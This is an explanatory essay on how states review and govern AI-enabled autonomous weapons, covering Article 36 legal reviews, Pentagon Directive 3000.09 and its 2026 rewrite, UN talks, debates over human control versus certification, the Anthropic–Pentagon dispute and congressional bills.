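Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish its findings. The article sets no procedure, standard of proof or acceptable error rate. The United States never joined the Protocol, but its military has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s as a matter of policy.

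A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers can't aim it at a military target or limit its effects. For a bomb, these questions are mostly about physics. The reviewer can look at how far test bombs landed from the aim point and leave the choice of aim point to the commander. When a weapon chooses its own targets, software makes part of that choice, so the reviewer also has to judge whether the weapon can distinguish a military target, such as a launcher, from a civilian object, such as a crane.

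Without a proof, the reviewer has to rely on tests, and the words "some or all circumstances" allow approval for some uses but not others. Suppose the launcher-finder controlled an autonomous drone, with the same error rates as before. In a closed military zone where half the vehicles are launchers, about 95% of its attacks would be on launchers. In a valley where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, only about 15% would be. A reviewer could reasonably approve the first use, with limits on area and time, and reject the second.

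A use that nobody has tested, such as the same zone in snow, is harder to judge. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether the use would be lawful, and a state that doesn't know has not met that requirement. This suggests that the approval should exclude snow until somebody has tested the drone in it, though the treaty doesn't say so explicitly and a government in a hurry might read it differently.

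Retraining the network can make a finished review obsolete, because the reviewer's evidence came from the earlier version. It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. Software that fires nothing is hardly a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it might count as a means or method of warfare if it shapes how an army attacks. A state that reads the article narrowly could field a system like Maven without a review and leave the legal judgment to whoever approves each strike.

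### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, since a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters at the revision's release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

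Human Rights Watch objects that neither version explains what level of judgement is appropriate or who determines it. Some flexibility is defensible, because shooting down a missile and bombing a house call for different amounts of deliberation. But a tester can't check a design against the word "appropriate" until somebody turns it into a specific requirement, such as a minimum review time or a list of evidence the operator must see.

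The testing duties are more concrete. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish each engagement within the intended time and area, or stop or request more input from the operator. Software changes require new tests to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

The directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean never attacking anything. That is sensible, but it leaves officials to decide how many wrong attacks are acceptable.

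The text requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI, the research chief must help turn the department's ethical principles, such as reliability and traceability, into testable requirements. The two duties probably differ because there is no specification for what the AI has to recognise.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Several kinds of system don't need it:

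| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets an operator has selected | no |
| Operator-supervised weapon that defends a crewed base, ship or vehicle from fast or massed attacks by striking objects | no |
| Operator-supervised weapon that defends a deployed drone by striking objects | no |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, on objects | no |
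| Other autonomous weapons | yes, unless waived |
| Mines, and software that isn't part of a weapon system | the directive doesn't apply |

A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as an operator selects the individual target or specific group. "Every tank of this model" is too broad to count as a specific group. However, the definition sets no standard for how carefully the operator must check a target. A weapon is exempt from the senior review whether its operator approves each target in two seconds or after a 20-minute check, although the duties on testing and legal review apply in both cases.

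Maven may fall outside the directive because it is software that passes recommendations to people and other systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would close a gap in the current text, under which a program that recommends hundreds of targets a day may need no senior approval, even though a drone that selects one target itself can need six signatures from senior officials.

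Outsiders can't easily tell how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. Congress has since sought more information through the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which covers notification of waivers and adds legal reviews to an earlier law on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons.

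### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), criticises earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI. It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it.

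A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allies or local civilians, so that the host country would expel American forces. This is a good argument for testing even on purely military grounds.

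The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece from that week, described the update as still pending and argued that it should build human control into the weapons themselves. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since, so the 2023 rules may have changed.

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to field many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots should begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers to the headquarters if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the headquarters needs.

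### Who does the testing

A requirement to test weapons has little effect without enough people to carry it out. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, sets standards for operational tests and judges whether major weapons have met them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The armed services run many tests of their own, so testing wouldn't necessarily fall by two-thirds. But an independent office matters because the services also want the weapons they test.

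Programme managers also need to know what to demand from suppliers. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI programme and a hypothetical conventional software programme through the planning documents that the Pentagon's software-buying process requires. At each step, they checked whether a manager could learn what to do from the official guidance. The guidance worked well for cybersecurity and for delivering software in stages. It was weak or absent on training data, on tracing which model produced which result, on when to retrain, and on what to do if performance drifts.

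Other Pentagon documents fill some of these gaps, but Lugo and Davis found that managers had to find and interpret that advice themselves. They recommend a special route for AI within the existing process. They studied written rules, and an experienced manager may do better than the guidance requires. Still, the gaps could cause problems for a targeting system. If a contract doesn't give the army access to the training data, testers may be unable to find out whether it included snow. If the contract doesn't specify what triggers retraining, the supplier and the army may each expect the other to notice a falling detection rate.

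### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Decisions are made by consensus, so one state can block them. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted provisions for a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) records the wording the group had provisionally accepted by 18 December 2025, with no provision final until the whole text was agreed.

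The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person sets the target's parameters in advance. A system that recommends a target and waits for approval does not meet it, so these provisions would not directly address hurried approvals in a targeting cell.

For the weapons it covers, the draft would prohibit any use whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. A strict reading might rule out a network whose mistakes surprise its own developers. A state could reply that it can still anticipate the worst outcome of using such a network in a weapon that carries two small warheads and can't leave an empty stretch of sea.

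The draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. States *should* limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission without human involvement, and be able to deactivate it in time. The draft also recommends legal reviews, repeated after significant changes to how a weapon identifies targets, and tests that include realistic simulations. It contains no error rates or sample sizes, and no outside body would check the tests. It recommends measures against automation bias but doesn't specify any.

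The phrase "context-appropriate" lets governments with different policies accept the same sentence. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares some of those policies. Britain's military AI rules require "appropriate human oversight", NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. An engineer can't determine from any of these phrases whether a person has to see the target.

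The expert group adopted its report in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it "heavily watered-down" and says both countries weakened the text. Løvold's newsletter openly favours a treaty, but its account of what followed in November describes the wording changes in useful detail.

At the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva, a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and reportedly to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by 3:30 on Saturday morning. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus,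 an instrument".

Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the experts will work on this text in 2027 and 2028 and that governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

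Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions in separate talks. Those treaties changed the behaviour of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. If they also stayed out of an autonomous-weapons treaty, it would not bind some of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

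### The case for compulsory human control

Supporters of compulsory human control start from the principle, also accepted in the expert group's draft, that the law of war places duties on states and people, not on machines. Someone has to judge whether the civilian deaths expected from an attack would be excessive, and no specification captures that judgement. A person can also notice something the designers didn't list, such as a wedding party.

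Human approval also slows the spread of an error. If 500 drones run the same faulty software, they may all make the same mistake within an hour, but if each attack needs approval, somebody may notice the problem after the first few strikes. Engineers can also prove that a release gate, the control that permits or blocks a strike, obeys the rule "no strike without approval". An army can inspect its own gates, but a rival state would struggle to verify that they remain in place, because a software update could remove them overnight.

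A law that requires human approval is weak if it does not also require time and evidence for the decision. Such a law would permit the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence.

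A five-second minimum would give an operator time to stop an obvious mistake, and the rule would make operation without a person the exception. But the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. The minimum would therefore guarantee time to intervene, but it wouldn't make operators likely to know when they should.

### The case for certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the demand for meaningful human control is misdirected. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings writes that the phrase could mean launching a weapon from thousands of miles away, or watching a screen until impact with a few seconds to call off the strike. Cummings argues that stress, workload and missing information make both kinds of control unreliable, and uses the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown as one of two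 main examples.

The other is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps. The review process missed the error, and the attack hit the coordinates supplied.

Cummings proposes certification at two levels. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. The weapon's makers and buyers would have to show that it identifies and engages that target better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it resists hacking. By this standard, a Tomahawk cruise missile qualifies against a fixed, well-mapped building. Weapons that use machine learning to recognise moving targets didn't qualify in 2019, and Cummings wanted people to keep recognising those targets until the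 weapons qualified. If such weapons ever proved better than people, armies would have a duty to use them.

That last claim is hard to dismiss. If a machine mistakes two civilians in 100 for fighters and soldiers mistake four, requiring soldiers to decide means two more deaths in every 100 such encounters. Machines don't panic or tire, and a drone can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot. The studies in which people worsened the results of a better machine also support the claim.

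The argument that more accurate machines would save lives has two weaknesses. First, machines may make more attacks possible. If people carry out 1,000 attacks and get 4% wrong, they make 40 mistakes. If a machine gets only 2% wrong but its use leads to 5,000 attacks, it makes 100. The lower error rate saves lives only if the number of attacks grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. Second, machine and human mistakes may harm different people. A machine could be better on average and still much worse at recognising a surrender.

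The embassy case also supports Cummings's argument less well than the Black Hawk case does. Certifying the bomb would not have prevented the mistake, which was made at the level where senior people certify the target. Better maps and a better review would have helped, as they might have at Minab. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen, but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

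### Missile defence

The need for speed is strongest when the target is an incoming missile. A missile that flies at 1,000 metres per second and appears 25 kilometres from a ship arrives in 25 seconds. If eight arrive together and one operator takes five seconds to approve each interception, the eighth approval comes 15 seconds after the missiles have hit. Cummings adds that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to notice a problem and react, but the number of decisions matters more here than reaction time.

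Nearly everyone in the dispute allows for missile defence. The directive exempts such defences from senior review, and ARI exempts them from its five-second requirement. The ICRC's proposed limits would also allow many of them. Missile defence is therefore a good reason for an exception, but not for rejecting human control elsewhere. The exception still puts friendly forces at risk, as when Patriot missiles killed allied airmen in 2003.

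The directive's exemption for weapons that defend deployed drones also needs scrutiny, because it applies wherever those drones are. A drone on its way to bomb a city is deployed, and a weapon defending it might strike a radar beside a block of flats.

ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for removing the human decision, but warns that without communications nobody can recall a drone that has made a mistake.

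### What a certificate could rest on

Cummings acknowledges that nobody has solved certification, because engineers can't predict when a vision system will misidentify something. Verification tools have improved since 2019, but engineers still can't prove that a system will identify targets correctly, and tests can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

The standard of "better than people" is easier to meet than near-perfection, because people make many mistakes. Let p₁ be the human error rate and p₂ the machine's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about

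n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials of each. If people misidentify 2% of vehicles and the machine 1%, that is about 2,300 trials apiece, which an army could manage. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, it is about 23,500.

Human performance is hard to measure for a comparison with machines. Soldiers under fire may do much worse than volunteers on a test range, who know that nobody will die. An army keen to buy the machine could also skew the results by comparing it with tired people with poor equipment. A fair test would compare the machine with the best practical alternative, which will often be a person using the same software and a second source of information.

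A defensible certificate would therefore be narrow, naming one version of the software, the target types, the surroundings and an expiry date. It could include proofs that the weapon stays within its boundary and obeys its release gate, along with measured error rates and a plan for detecting changes in them. This could work for ships in a closed sea or radars in a desert. For people in a town, whether the machine was right would depend on what each person intended, which testers often wouldn't know.

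Human control needs the same kind of evidence. If an army relies on an operator to catch errors, the operator is part of the safety system, and the army can measure how many errors the operator misses by planting some deliberately. An army could certify the machine and its operators together, and require a person wherever the two measurably do better than the machine alone, although Cummings presents certification as an alternative to human control.

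American makers of military weapons generally aren't liable for battlefield accidents, and Cummings would end that protection. ARI would require suppliers to show, before they win a contract, how they tested a model, what data they trained it on, and how it is known to fail. Either change would give suppliers a reason to look for failures before their systems are used in war, though liability might also drive careful companies out of the business and leave it to careless ones.

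### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic, a supplier whose Claude model works with Maven, then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that the most advanced AI models weren't yet reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in illegal mass surveillance. He said it wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful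 purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it reviewed the case.

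Those lawsuits concerned the penalties, while the government set its policy on future contracts separately, in the June memorandum. The White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

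Neither side said publicly that it wanted Claude to select and attack targets alone in 2026, but they disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon could fairly argue that elected leaders and commanders answer for military decisions, that a supplier can't see the whole operation, and that soldiers shouldn't depend on software a company might switch off.

Anthropic could fairly reply that a supplier knows its model's failures better than the buyer does. The Pentagon's test manual had left out generative AI because methods for testing it weren't mature. "Lawful" is also a loose limit because the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have covered decision support, where Claude was already in use and a person's approval may add little.

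### Bills in Congress

An act of Congress would be harder to rewrite than a directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, drawing largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, so it could still change or drop these provisions.

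According to the Arms Control Association, the draft bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also require the Pentagon to run a database of failures and near misses, write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law, and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

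Other Democratic proposals go further in some respects. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar AI from nuclear targeting as well as from launch decisions. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly have also introduced bills.

The database could be the most useful provision. Nobody outside the Pentagon can now count how often a system nominated the wrong target and a person stopped it, and the near misses recorded in the database would include some of those cases. The duty to allow intervention may be the most contentious, because a drone built to keep flying through jamming can't receive an operator's commands while it is jammed. The committee would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against enemies who adapt, which would be hard on the budget the Pentagon has proposed for that office.
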